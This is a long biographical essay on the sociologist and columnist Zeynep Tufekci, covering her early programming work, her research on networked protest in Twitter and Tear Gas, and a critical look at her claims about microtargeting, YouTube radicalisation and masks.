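# Zeynep Tufekci: her career as programmer, sociologist and columnist

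## From programming in Istanbul to a doctorate in Texas

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist who studies how digital technology affects politics, protest and everyday social life. She holds the Henry G. Bryant chair of Sociology and Public Affairs at Princeton University and writes an opinion column for The New York Times. The radiologists' society RSNA calls her a "techno-sociologist" in its speaker biography *Zeynep Tufekci PhD,MA*, after her own name for her field.

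Tufekci grew up in Istanbul and learned programming before sociology. She studied computer science and then took a BA in sociology at Istanbul University in 1995, according to Columbia University's *Meet Columbia Journalism School Faculty Tenured in 2022*. Her programming qualification came from Boğaziçi University, which English-language biographies often call Bosphorus University. The CV attached to her expert opinion on a planned "smart city" in Toronto, *Affidavit of Zeynep Tufekci* (2019), lists it as an undated undergraduate degree in computer programming. Cato Unbound's contributor's note, *Zeynep Tufekci*, gives the subject as computer science, but her own wording is safer.

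### The IBM network

Tufekci's second programming job was with IBM in Turkey. Ben Smith (2020), in *How Zeynep Tufekci Keeps Getting the Big Things Right*, a profile for The New York Times, dates the job to the mid-1990s, so it probably overlapped with her sociology degree. When interviewers ask how she went from programming to sociology, she talks about this job.

She gave a detailed account of it in the Morehead-Cain Foundation's *Sitting Down with Zeynep Tufekci* (2018). Her project involved writing and compiling programs on a mainframe, a large central computer that she believed was older than she was. When she had questions about it she couldn't answer, she asked on IBM's internal network, which had forums for employees worldwide. Somebody in another part of the world replied that they had written the software and explained how it worked. Smith adds that she liked the anonymity, since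 a colleague in Japan could not tell her age or gender from a technical question.

This was more striking because Turkey at the time had what Tufekci calls a censored and closed public sphere, the places and media in which citizens learn about and argue over common affairs. The public did not yet have the internet. In a later interview, BuzzFeed News' *Did This All Really Start With The Zapatistas?*, she recalled growing up with a single television channel that showed American series such as *Little House on the Prairie*. At work, she could talk to people in Japan, and she concluded that networks like IBM's would "change everything" once ordinary people had them.

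On IBM's help forum, Tufekci had seen that a junior programmer in Istanbul could reach the one person who knew the answer, regardless of distance or rank. She could only guess whether political talk would change in the same way when a state wanted to prevent it. IBM's staff shared an employer and a set of machines, and a question about an old mainframe threatened no government. She is also telling the story more than twenty years later, knowing that the networks did spread.

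Still, the guess led her to the question she set out to study: how does new technology change a society? Some science fiction, she told the Morehead-Cain Foundation, invents a marvellous machine and plays with it, while other science fiction explores what the machine would do to the way people live together. *The Jetsons*, the 1960s American cartoon about a family of the future, is the first kind. The Jetsons have flying cars, but they are an idealised suburban family of the 1950s: the husband works, the wife shops, the daughter is on the phone. *The Flintstones*, set in the Stone Age, has the same family. The writers could imagine any gadget but not a different household. Tufekci objects that this is unrealistic, because a country that changes its technical infrastructure will change its social infrastructure too.

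### The Zapatistas and Chiapas

When Tufekci first got internet access, everybody online seemed to be discussing an uprising in southern Mexico. The Zapatistas, an insurgent movement among indigenous communities in the state of Chiapas, had begun their revolt in 1994, on the day the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) came into force. The communities feared that the treaty would threaten their communal ownership of land.

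Tufekci told BuzzFeed News that the foreign support came from campaigners in several countries who had used email to organise against NAFTA. They had just failed to stop the agreement or add the labour and environmental protections they wanted, but their network survived and took up the Zapatistas' cause. Subcomandante Marcos, the rebels' masked, pipe-smoking spokesman, helped by attracting foreigners' interest. Tufekci joined one of the email lists, the Zapatista Solidarity Network, and Smith writes that it gave her a community of friends and sparring partners.

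Tufekci moved to Austin for graduate school in the late 1990s, more or less by chance. She knew some people there and applied, though by her own account she knew nothing about graduate school. Austin had a large solidarity movement, and people in it kept talking about how the Zapatistas used the internet. Tufekci didn't believe everything she heard, so she went to Chiapas in 1998 to see for herself.

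The villages had no electricity. The people there were running what looked to Tufekci like a traditional peasant insurgency, though the whole world was calling them internet revolutionaries. All the internet activity was happening elsewhere, among their sympathisers. One young woman asked Tufekci to photograph her with her children, because they were growing up and she had no pictures of them. The request reached Tufekci through a chain of translation between Tojolabal, Spanish, English and Turkish.

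Tufekci came away conflicted about the hype, because she thought it was keeping people alive. In Oaxaca, another southern state, she saw the Mexican army crushing a similar movement that had no foreign network behind it, while the Zapatistas, who had foreign attention, were fairly well protected. She was one visitor comparing two cases, and the two states may have differed in other ways that mattered to the army. Still, the comparison goes beyond the IBM story, in which the person who gained from the network was the one using it. On Tufekci's reading, the network in Chiapas changed the position of people who had never used it by changing who was watching them.

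Tufekci later traced a line from these email lists to the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, and from there to the movements she describes in her 2017 book, *Twitter and Tear Gas*. Smith calls her the only person he has ever spoken with who believes that the modern age began with Zapatista solidarity. She told him that the theory had nothing to do with how the movement affected her personally. Her experience may still have influenced it, since she belonged to the network before she studied it.

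### Two theses about computers and work

Given all this, one might expect her graduate work to be about protest. It was about jobs.

Tufekci received an MA in Radio, Television and Film from the University of Texas at Austin in 1999. Her thesis was titled "Mental Deskilling in the Age of the Smart Machine". Deskilling happens when a machine takes over the part of a job that needed training or judgement, so that the employer can fill the job with someone less skilled and cheaper. The classic examples come from factories, but judging by its title, the thesis applied the idea to mental work. The title also echoes *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, a 1988 book in which Shoshana Zuboff argued that computers could either drain the skill from a job or give workers a better understanding of it. The word "deskilling" suggests that Tufekci was concerned with the loss of skill.

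Tufekci received her doctorate from the University of Texas in 2004, with a dissertation called "In Search of Lost Jobs: The Rhetoric and Practice of Computer Skills Training". Neither Columbia University nor her own CV names the department that awarded it, though profiles sometimes give the impression that it was a sociology degree. Columbia and the CV both list her BA from Istanbul as a sociology degree.

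The fieldwork is easier to identify. In May 2001 a policy institute at the university published *Evaluating the Community Technology Training Program at Reagan and Travis High Schools*, by Strover, Straubhaar and Tufekcioglu (an earlier form of Tufekci's name). Her CV lists further evaluations of a community technology training centre, ending in 2003 with a three-year overview for the Department of Education. In January 2004 she wrote an article for The Washington Post, which she later reposted on her blog as *Hi-Tech does not mean high-quality jobs*, about a computer-training programme in Austin that she had studied for three years. She does not name the programme, but the city, dates and subject fit the evaluations, and the argument closely fits the title of her dissertation.

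Tufekci was responding to rhetoric from President George W. Bush, who had just announced a "Jobs for the 21st Century" initiative on the theory that workers needed new skills to find employment. She argued that Austin had already built the programme Bush was describing, with money, committed staff, and the backing of local businesses, the city and its colleges. Many of the trainees had lost assembly-line jobs in the high-tech industry. They could explain how to connect a motherboard to a disk drive but had never used a mouse. Classes ran three hours an evening, four days a week, and many trainees never missed one.

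Most of them still could not find decent jobs. When she interviewed many of them later, some were fixing furniture, cleaning houses or painting walls, and others had no work at all. The jobs within reach that used computers were for secretaries and receptionists, and they paid poorly. Men believed nobody would hire them for those jobs, and many of the women thought bosses wanted someone young, thin and pretty.

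Tufekci attributes this to a shortage of good jobs in Austin, although the trainees had been told that they lacked skills. She cited projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics that by 2010 only 20.7 per cent of jobs would require a college degree, which 25 per cent of the population already had, while 42.7 per cent of openings would need only short on-the-job training. If there are few good jobs, training one applicant mostly moves that person ahead of another. One trainee, who understood this, told Tufekci that she had come to "learn the lingo" because employers had so many applicants that they turned away anyone who couldn't claim to know computers, whether or not the job involved them. She got a job as an accounting assistant.

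Tufekci presented papers on the same material with titles such as "Skills as Cultural Capital in a Segmented Labor Market", and the trainee's story illustrates what that title means. Cultural capital is knowledge that marks a person as the right sort of candidate, apart from any use it has in the work. A segmented labour market is divided into good jobs and bad jobs, with few ways of getting from the bad to the good, so a person can acquire the skill and still stay in the same segment.

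The evidence comes from one well-run programme followed over several years, so it is hard to blame the results on bad teaching or lazy students. But in the article Tufekci doesn't say how many trainees found work or compare them with similar people who had no training, so we can't tell how much the classes improved anyone's chances. The training also took place in Austin in the aftermath of the dot-com crash. The case does show that good training was not enough for many of these people at that time, contrary to the claim she was disputing.

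Tufekci thought the programme had some value. Trainees told her they had refinanced their houses online and cured sick goats with advice from the internet, and that they no longer felt stupid. One woman made a flier for her cleaning business, kept her accounts on a spreadsheet and looked up directions to her clients' homes, but she still cleaned those homes on her hands and knees, twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Tufekci wanted such programmes funded for the benefits they did provide, and wanted politicians to stop offering them as a substitute for better jobs.

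In an early biographical note, *Zeynep Tufekci*, she described her dissertation as a study of gender, race, social class and the digital divide, the gap between people who have computers and know how to use them and those who do not. She returned to the subject as a co-editor of *Inequity in the Technopolis* (2012), which reports a ten-year study of programmes against the digital divide in Austin. Her own chapter, *Past and Future Divides* (2012), examines the assumptions behind the city's effort to remake itself around high technology, including that job training would take care of those who lost out.

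Tufekci's theses moved away from the subjects she had encountered at IBM and in Chiapas, but she found the same mistake in the job-training debate that she finds in *The Jetsons*. Policymakers had imagined a workforce full of new machines without thinking hard enough about who would get which job.

### Techno-sociology

Techno-sociology is Tufekci's name for the study of how digital technology and social life change each other. In the note on her early work, she wrote that she was fascinated by how technology and society "co-evolve". In 2018 she told the Morehead-Cain Foundation that the design of the big online platforms was not inevitable, because money, politics and legislation (or the lack of it) had produced it.

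This separates the field from computer science, which is mainly concerned with what machines can compute and how to build systems that do it. Tufekci complains that engineers with no social science create things that "make sense on paper" but behave quite differently once people start using them. She also criticizes commentators who write about the effects of technology without knowing how it works, because their ideas of what it should do may make no technical sense. She advised students to learn some of both fields.

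In July 2021, at a live recording of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, an audience member asked Tufekci what programming had done for her as a sociologist. She answered that she can read the papers (Conversations with Tyler, *Zeynep Tufekci on the Sociology of The Moment*, 2021). Before the pandemic, she had planned a book on machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. She said that she would never advance the science herself but could follow it, while someone looking only at the social impacts might not. She approaches other fields the same way, reading textbooks and primary research papers and then applying sociology to what she has learned. She doesn't consider this interdisciplinary work, since she stays rooted in one discipline and goes out from there.

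Academics tend to call working in other people's fields dabbling, and Tufekci accepts that it can be. She said that if you are overconfident in another field, you can end up "completely out of your depth". She recommends being careful and humble, which is sound advice but hard to follow, because overconfident people rarely notice their overconfidence.

In the same conversation, for example, Cowen challenged her claim in The Atlantic that American airlines had inflated their share prices by using spare cash to buy back their own stock. Economists, he said, mostly think that buybacks make little difference to what a company is worth. Tufekci did not at first remember writing the sentence. She then conceded that she had no strong opinion on buybacks in general, and made a reasonable but narrower objection to companies that pay their executives lavishly and turn to the taxpayer at the first sign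 of trouble.

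## University posts and research on protest movements

Tufekci calls herself a sociologist, but only two of the four universities where she has been a professor placed her in a sociology department. The first was the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where she was a visiting assistant professor from 2005 to 2008 and then an assistant professor until 2011. She then moved to the School of Information and Library Science at the University of North Carolina (UNC) in Chapel Hill. According to Columbia University, she joined UNC as an assistant professor in 2011 and received tenure in 2016.

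Tufekci was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society in 2011–12 and stayed on as a faculty associate. In 2012 she became a fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. That fellowship ended in 2014 according to the center's own list, but in 2013 according to other biographies. She was an Andrew Carnegie Fellow in 2015–16.

Tufekci was a principal researcher at CITAP, a UNC research centre on technology and public life. CITAP announced that she would spend 2021–22 as a visiting professor at Columbia Journalism School, where she planned to draft a book and research security tools for journalists. The school then announced in *Professor Zeynep Tufekci to Assume Role as Inaugural Director* (2022) that she had transferred her tenure from UNC to Columbia and would become the first director of its Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security on 1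 July 2022. The founder of craigslist had funded the Newmark Center with a $10 million gift.

Tufekci soon left Columbia for Princeton's Bryant chair, probably in summer 2023. The sociologist Douglas Massey held the chair from 2005 until he became emeritus on 1 July 2023, according to Princeton University's *Thirteen faculty members transfer emeritus status* (2023), so she cannot have taken it before then. Princeton's sociology department had a web page for her by late August. Princeton seems not to have announced the exact date, and neither university seems to have given a reason for the move. When Columbia Journalism School (2023) announced that Margaret Sullivan, a media columnist, would run the Newmark Center from January 2024, it did not mention Tufekci. Professors often move without giving a reason, and a named chair in one's own discipline is an ordinary reason to go. Princeton's biography,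 *Zeynep Tufekci*, also lists her as associated faculty at the center where she had been a fellow a decade earlier, and as director of a lab on AI and society.

### From Tunisia to Gezi Park

Tufekci became known at UNC for her research on networked protest, which people coordinate mainly through digital networks, with little formal organisation. When the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings against authoritarian governments in the Middle East and North Africa, began in Tunisia in December 2010, she already knew many of the people who would speak for it online.

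In *Zeynep Tufekci*, a 2018 interview for the PBS programme Frontline, she said that these people "didn't just pop out of nowhere". Small groups of bloggers from North Africa, Lebanon and Syria had been meeting at conferences for years. Their governments mostly left them alone, partly because officials thought the internet was for games and cat pictures, and partly because many of the bloggers had technical jobs that seemed good for economic development.

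Tunisia's government routinely responded to local unrest by sealing off the town, censoring the news and waiting for the protest to die. It had done this when people in a mining town protested, and it tried again a couple of years later, after a fruit seller set himself on fire in late 2010. This time Tunisians at home and abroad kept passing the news to one another and to journalists, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled. Egyptians could then ask Tunisians how they had done it.

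Egypt's own uprising followed within weeks, centred on Tahrir Square in Cairo. Tufekci worked with a survey of 1,050 Tahrir protesters from February 2011. That September she presented findings from it at her old Harvard centre, now called the Berkman Klein Center, in a talk on how new media affect collective action under authoritarian rule. The sample is large for a protest survey, but it leaves out everyone who stayed at home, so it cannot show by itself that social media brought people into the square. Her interviews help explain how social media might have done so. Many protesters mentioned a Facebook page called We Are All Khaled Said, named after a young man whom Egyptian police had tortured and killed. He had not been very political, and they thought the same could happen to them.

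In 2013, protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul, Tufekci's home city, which the Turkish authorities planned to bulldoze for shops and housing. Tufekci went there to interview them, wearing a helmet because of the flying tear gas canisters. She drew all this fieldwork together in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which Yale University Press published in 2017 and which is free to read under a Creative Commons licence.

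### Why fast protests are fragile

The book's central argument has four steps:

1. Before digital networks, gathering a large crowd took long and tedious organising.
2. The people who did that organising learned how to settle disagreements and make decisions together.
3. Digital tools let a movement gather the crowd without the tedious work.
4. A movement can therefore fill a square before it has learned to decide anything, and a government can infer less from the full square than it once could.

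Tufekci argues that the slow work of organising a protest, before phones sped it up, did more than gather a crowd.

Tufekci contrasts recent protests with the March on Washington of August 1963, when about 250,000 people came to demand jobs and civil rights after months of planning and years of earlier campaigns. Bayard Rustin and the other organisers had to arrange buses, food, toilets and a sound system by letter, telephone and meeting, and keep rival organisations in one coalition. On the day, the older leaders persuaded John Lewis, the youngest of the main speakers, to soften a speech that some of their allies would not accept. They could do this at the last minute because they had been bargaining with one another for a long time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reviewer of Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) credits the painstaking early work with helping the movement to endure.

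The Gezi protests went "from almost zero to a massive movement within days", in Tufekci's words. Pictures of police clashing with protesters spread on Facebook and Twitter and brought more people out. Because nobody had needed to build an organisation to gather them, the protesters had no accepted way to choose a strategy or negotiate.

Tufekci's term for what the Gezi protesters lacked is "network internalities". *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Alexander's post for an online book club, quotes her definition of these as "the benefits and collective capabilities attained during the process of forming durable networks". The phrase plays on "network externalities", economists' term for how a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Internalities come from the work of building the network, whatever its size. People who have argued over bus timetables for six months know whom to trust, who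 gives way and who gets things done. In passages that the blogger rivkat discusses, Tufekci says this takes "constant work of negotiation and interaction".

Without it, a movement is liable to "tactical freeze", in which it cannot change course after its first rapid expansion and keeps repeating what worked. Tufekci asked activists what they would do next, and they kept referring back to Tahrir Square. These activists had grown up under autocracy and distrusted representatives of any kind.

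A movement without leaders has advantages, since a government has no leader to buy off or arrest. But in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze*, Tufekci says that such a movement also cannot negotiate, either with its opponents or among its own members. According to the 2017 review on the legal scholar's blog The Laboratorium, these groups can quickly supply a field hospital but struggle to decide who will speak at an assembly.

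Tufekci compares all this to climbing Everest. As Schneier (2017) retells it in *Book Review*, Sherpas carry the supplies and lay the ropes and ladders, so people with little training can reach the top. But the mountain is as dangerous as ever, and these climbers are in trouble when something goes wrong. Schneier, a security technologist, adds that Tufekci thinks modern protests are different from older ones but not necessarily less effective, and that a crowd of a given size now comes at an earlier stage in a movement's life.

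Tufekci treats a protest as a signal to the government of what the movement could do later. She divides that potential into three capacities, which the reviewer for the law website Jotwell defines. Narrative capacity is the ability to get the public's attention and tell the movement's story. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt the government's business as usual. Electoral capacity is the ability to credibly threaten politicians' chances of winning elections. A movement may have one without the others. Occupy, the 2011 movement against economic inequality, changed what Americans talked about, but many of its members distrusted representative government and avoided elections. The conservative Tea Party, by contrast, set out directly to influence elections.

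A crowd of a quarter of a million people was hard to assemble in 1963, so a politician who saw one could assume that somebody had organised it and could do so again. The Jotwell reviewer applies this to the Women's March, which followed Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, and argues that a government can ignore even an enormous one-day protest if it sees no threat to its electoral chances.

### Censorship as the denial of attention

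Governments learned too, and Tufekci thinks the cleverer ones stopped trying to keep information from people. She told BuzzFeed News that politics is basically the ability to focus attention on a given thing, which means a censor who can prevent that focus doesn't need to hide the facts.

Tufekci cites President Hosni Mubarak's shutdown of Egypt's internet and mobile phones during the 2011 uprising as an example of how not to respond to a protest movement. Activists smuggled in satellite phones and found a working internet provider within a couple of days, and the shutdown became world news. Parents who had been checking on their children by phone could no longer reach them, so they went to the square, where they knew the children were.

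Tufekci's example of a government responding effectively to protest is Hong Kong in 2014. Students were occupying a commercial district to demand open elections, and early pictures of police using pepper spray on young people with umbrellas had won them sympathy. The authorities then pulled the police back. Thugs who had attacked the students also withdrew, and Tufekci said she would bet money that the government was involved in their withdrawal. Her account of the government's motive is a guess, and a government might also restrain its police because violence harms it in other ways.

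She has better evidence in research by the political scientists Gary King and Jennifer Pan on China's "50 Cent Army", people who post online on behalf of the state. These posters rarely argue with critics. Around a sensitive date, such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, they fill the conversation with another topic, perhaps a scandal about a film star. They may also cast doubt on what people have seen. Tufekci argues that older censorship blocked access to information, while the newer kind breaks the link between getting information and acting on it.

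Flooding people with claims can have the same effect. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci describes people who were good at checking reports from citizen journalists until a round-the-clock curfew made their methods useless. They then resorted to listing claims and counterclaims, and readers could either keep believing what they already believed or give up. She likens this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through.

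Platforms could cut activists off from their audience without government involvement. Before the Arab Spring, Tufekci was already comparing Facebook and Google to shopping malls, which look like public streets but whose owners can stop people from handing out leaflets. She told Frontline that an Egyptian dissident's post documenting police brutality disappeared behind a copyright notice, and that Facebook pages with hundreds of thousands of followers disappeared without explanation. When the people who ran the pages could not get an answer from the companies, they wrote to her. She spent hours at a time asking acquaintances at the companies to look into it.

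"Denial of attention" is a useful idea, but it can be applied too widely. The public ignores most causes even without censorship, so a neglected protest is not evidence of a plot. The idea is better supported where researchers can identify the distraction and the people paid to produce it, as in China. Tufekci also dismisses the older methods too quickly. In November 2019 Iran cut off nearly all internet access for about a week while its security forces killed hundreds of people in protests over fuel prices, and the government survived.

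### Objections and later protests

People who study nonviolent action found parts of the book familiar. In *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018), Waging Nonviolence's reviewer points out that scholars had already covered narrative capacity exhaustively as framing theory, and that disruptive capacity is much the same as the established list of methods for protest and noncooperation. The complaint is fair about the labels, but framing theory doesn't include Tufekci's main claim that digital tools have weakened the connection between the size of a crowd and any of these capacities.

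A more awkward precedent comes from the women's movement. Tufekci herself cites "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s in which the feminist Jo Freeman argued that groups without formal leaders end up with informal ones whom nobody chose or can remove. Those groups had this problem before Twitter existed, so the cause may be a political culture that dislikes leaders, and the technology may be incidental. I think the best answer on Tufekci's behalf is about scale.

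Leaderless discussion groups in 1970 usually stayed small or fell apart, but a leaderless movement in 2013 could attract national attention before it had to make its first hard decision.

The comparison between Washington and Gezi also has a weakness, because the two protests differed in much more than their organisation. The marchers of 1963 could hope to win over the president and Congress, while the Gezi protesters faced a government that sent police to clear the park. Many slowly built movements have also failed, which is easy to forget when the example is one of the most successful marches in history. Gezi was not a complete failure either, since the park survived.

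Egypt's politics after Mubarak's resignation fit Tufekci's argument much better than the uprising itself. The crowd in Tahrir Square formed in days, and Mubarak resigned within three weeks. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had spent decades building an organisation, then won the presidency in 2012, and the army, which was also already organised, took power in 2013. The young protesters had been able to bring down a president but had no comparable means of deciding who came next. In October 2013, Tufekci gave a talk at Harvard called "Getting from No to Go".

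Hong Kong's 2019 protests are a harder case. The protesters had no central leadership, yet they avoided a tactical freeze. They changed tactics constantly, moving between districts and voting on plans in online forums. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests, and that November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils, which looks a good deal like electoral capacity. Beijing imposed a national security law the following year and crushed the movement, but better organisation probably would not have prevented this. Some of the protesters had been through the 2014 protests, so Tufekci could reply that they had built their internalities slowly. If so, a movement can build them over several waves of protest without ever having formal leaders.

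In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms and set off protests led by young people already angry about corruption. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters then debated the succession on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office as interim prime minister within the week. A movement with almost no formal organisation had agreed on a candidate, which Tufekci's argument suggests it could not do. Still, nobody could check who was voting, and the appointment depended on the president and the army. Agreeing on one respected caretaker until an election is also much easier than agreeing on what a new government should do.

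## From a blog to a New York Times column

Tufekci started writing for the public around 2010 on her blog, Technosociology, alongside her university job. In August 2015 she told its readers in *New place I write* (2015) that she was now a contributing opinion writer for The New York Times, writing every month. She was still writing for The Message, a publication on the blogging platform Medium.

By 2019 she also had columns in Wired and Scientific American. In a Wired column that September, "All I Ever Wanted Was a One-Trick Pony", she asked why so many digital tools distract people instead of helping them. In Scientific American that May, she explained why fans hated the last season of *Game of Thrones*. She argued that the early seasons told a sociological story, in which institutions and circumstances drove the characters, while the last season told a psychological one about a few individuals.

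The Atlantic hired her as a contributing writer in September 2019, according to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci joins 'The Atlantic' as contributing writer*. Late in 2020 she launched Insight, a newsletter with paid subscriptions. She wrote in *Welcome to Insight* that she wanted a better back-and-forth with readers than she could get on Twitter.

In March 2021, Tufekci still called herself a contributing writer for the Times in *Where to find me now* (2021). Her Times column began that August, two years before she moved to Princeton. Kathleen Kingsbury, the newspaper's opinion editor, announced it on 27 August in *Introducing Times Opinion's newest columnist* (2021). The same day, Tufekci told her subscribers in *New pieces, new projects* that she was "now a regular columnist there" and had stopped charging them.

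A contributing opinion writer is an outside author who writes regularly for the opinion section, while a columnist has a standing post there. The difference was easy to miss on the New York Times website, which gave both the same kind of author page. Kara Swisher was publishing almost weekly when a spokesperson for the newspaper told Hmm Daily that she was a contributor (*Who Is a New York Times Opinion Columnist*, 2018). Tufekci's column has since ranged well beyond technology. By February 2023 she had written about the British royals, neglected software and bird flu, as she noted in *Who should worry about H5N1?* (2023).

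### "Right on the big things"

In his 2020 profile, Smith wrote that Tufekci had "quietly made a habit of being right on the big things". His examples included her 2013 warning that Facebook could fuel ethnic cleansing. Four years later, Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country, and United Nations investigators concluded that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred against the Rohingya.

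When a journalist lists someone's successes in hindsight, readers can't tell how often that person was wrong. Tufekci has sometimes been wrong. In July 2021 she told Conversations with Tyler that the pandemic was "going to end relatively soon", but more than 400,000 Americans died of Covid between then and the end of 2022. Checking how some of her best-known claims have held up is more informative than such a list.

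### Microtargeting

Political campaigns use microtargeting to send different messages to different voters, based on data about each one. At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in 2012, Tufekci sat on a panel with Teddy Goff, the digital director of President Obama's re-election campaign. Goff was enthusiastic about the technique, but Tufekci objected that campaigns would more likely use it to sow division. That November she wrote about her worries in a Times op-ed called "Beware the Smart Campaign". She later said that Facebook's targeting was "really open to misinformation and misuse", in an interview excerpted by the Social Science Research Council.

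Part of the danger is to the public sphere. Everyone can see a television advertisement, so opponents and reporters can answer it. If only a few thousand selected people see a message, others may not know there is anything to answer.

During the 2016 election, for example, a Trump campaign official told Bloomberg Businessweek that the campaign was running "three major voter suppression operations", one of them aimed at Black voters. Russian operatives also bought Facebook ads targeting people on opposite sides of American racial disputes. After Trump won, Goff sent Tufekci a note to say she had been right.

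Goff's concession is generous, but he had just been Hillary Clinton's chief digital strategist, and the losing side in an election has reason to think highly of the winner's methods. It's much less clear that microtargeting changes many minds. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues tested it by using software to match advertisements to people. In their first experiment, the matched advertisements were on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives, but most of that advantage came from one of two policy issues. They detected no added benefit from matching on more than one personal characteristic. Tufekci was right about how campaigns would use the technique, but there is much less support for the fear that it would let them steer individual voters.

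### YouTube

While writing about Donald Trump's supporters in 2016, Tufekci watched videos of his rallies to check some quotations. YouTube then began recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial to her. She opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories, including claims that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September. She saw the same pattern with harmless subjects, as videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons.

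She described this in a 2017 TED talk and then in a Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), where she wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube's recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a viewer next, and Google, which owns YouTube, earns more from advertising the longer people watch. Tufekci suspected that the algorithm, which YouTube had built to keep people watching, had come to recommend material more extreme than whatever they started with because people stay for it. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving fattier and more sugary food until its customers' tastes adjust.

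Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's test unscientific but noted that The Wall Street Journal had reached similar conclusions. Tufekci admitted that good data was hard to get because Google was reluctant to share it. She cited both the Journal's investigation and the findings of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, but these sources were not fully independent, because Chaslot had helped with the Journal's investigation.

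Her claim has two parts. The first, that YouTube recommended more extreme videos than people had chosen, is supported by decent evidence. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. Chaslot and two colleagues later calculated that it was recommending conspiracy videos about 40 per cent less often than before, which suggests that it had been recommending many of them. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 automated accounts and found that the share of recommendations from "problematic" channels grew as the accounts kept watching, most of all for accounts on the far right, but never exceeded about 2.5 per cent. An earlier audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that the algorithm favoured mainstream news over fringe channels.

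The other part of her claim is that the recommendations radicalised people, and the evidence is mostly against it. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which includes the period Tufekci wrote about. They found that the audience for far-right videos was small and stable, and found no evidence that recommendations were systematically creating it. Its members tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. Another study, which *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) summarises, found that viewers of extremist channels mostly had high levels of racial or gender resentment already, and reached the channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

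For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), researchers set up more than 150 Google accounts and had automated viewers, or bots, watch what real people had watched. Some bots then kept copying their person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups shows the algorithm's effect. On average, the bots that relied on the algorithm ended up with less partisan videos than the people had picked for themselves, and the effect was strongest for the most partisan viewers.

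In Tufekci's defence, the bots tested YouTube after its 2019 changes, which public criticism like hers may have helped to bring about. Averages can also hide a few people whom the recommendations did change, and even a tiny fraction of YouTube's audience is a lot of people. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), published in November, deals with "structural asymmetries" in YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Such asymmetries would affect what YouTube recommends to people, but we would still need to know how the recommendations affect them. As things stand, the description "great radicalizer" was too strong.

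### Masks

Tufekci's pandemic writing started at the end of February 2020 with an overdue article for Scientific American on how households should prepare for the coronavirus. She argued that if people stocked up on food and prescriptions and stayed home, fewer would fall ill at the same time and hospitals could cope. Epidemiologists call this flattening the curve. Tufekci later searched two news databases and found no earlier article that used the term.

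She expected to stop there, but health authorities were telling the public not to wear masks. On 1 March, according to Stratechery's *Unmasking Twitter*, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised healthy people to wear a mask only if they were looking after somebody who might be infected. The US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks would not protect the public but that health workers needed them.

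Tufekci set out her objections on Twitter that day and waited for a doctor to write the article. Nobody did, so she published it in the Times on 17 March. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired* (2020), she argued that the official position contradicted itself, since masks that protect hospital workers would protect other people too. Officials also said that ordinary people would wear masks badly. She replied that people also wash their hands badly, and the authorities respond by teaching them how. She wanted officials to admit the shortage and trust the public to leave the best masks for hospitals. She later gave Conversations with Tyler a more sociological reason: if only sick people are supposed to wear masks, nobody who is sick will want to be seen in one.

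The Times was still giving its readers the official advice a week later, according to *Counter-Disinformation Is Dead* (2020). On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice and recommended face coverings for the public. Michael Basso, a CDC scientist who had been arguing for masks inside the agency, told Smith that Tufekci's public criticism had been the "tipping point".

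Basso was in a position to know, but he is only one witness, and he agreed with Tufekci. The CDC's stated reason was new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, and other campaigners were pressing for masks at the same time. The op-ed probably helped, though we can't say how much. A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the op-ed, *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired*, objects that Tufekci gave no evidence that the official message had reduced trust in the authorities, though it calls the claim plausible.

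*Face Mask Use in the Community for Reducing the Spread of COVID-19* covers the research on whether masks work that was available by 22 April 2020, which is close to what Tufekci had to go on. In three randomised trials with 4,017 participants, the odds of infection were about 10 per cent lower for people assigned masks, but the result was also compatible with anything from a 22 per cent reduction to a 5 per cent increase. Tufekci told Conversations with Tyler that in a crisis this was enough, given the physics of masks and the experience of East Asian countries. She argued that if masks proved useless, officials could change the advice a month later and would have lost nothing. This overlooks her own argument that officials lose trust when they tell the public something and then have to take it back.

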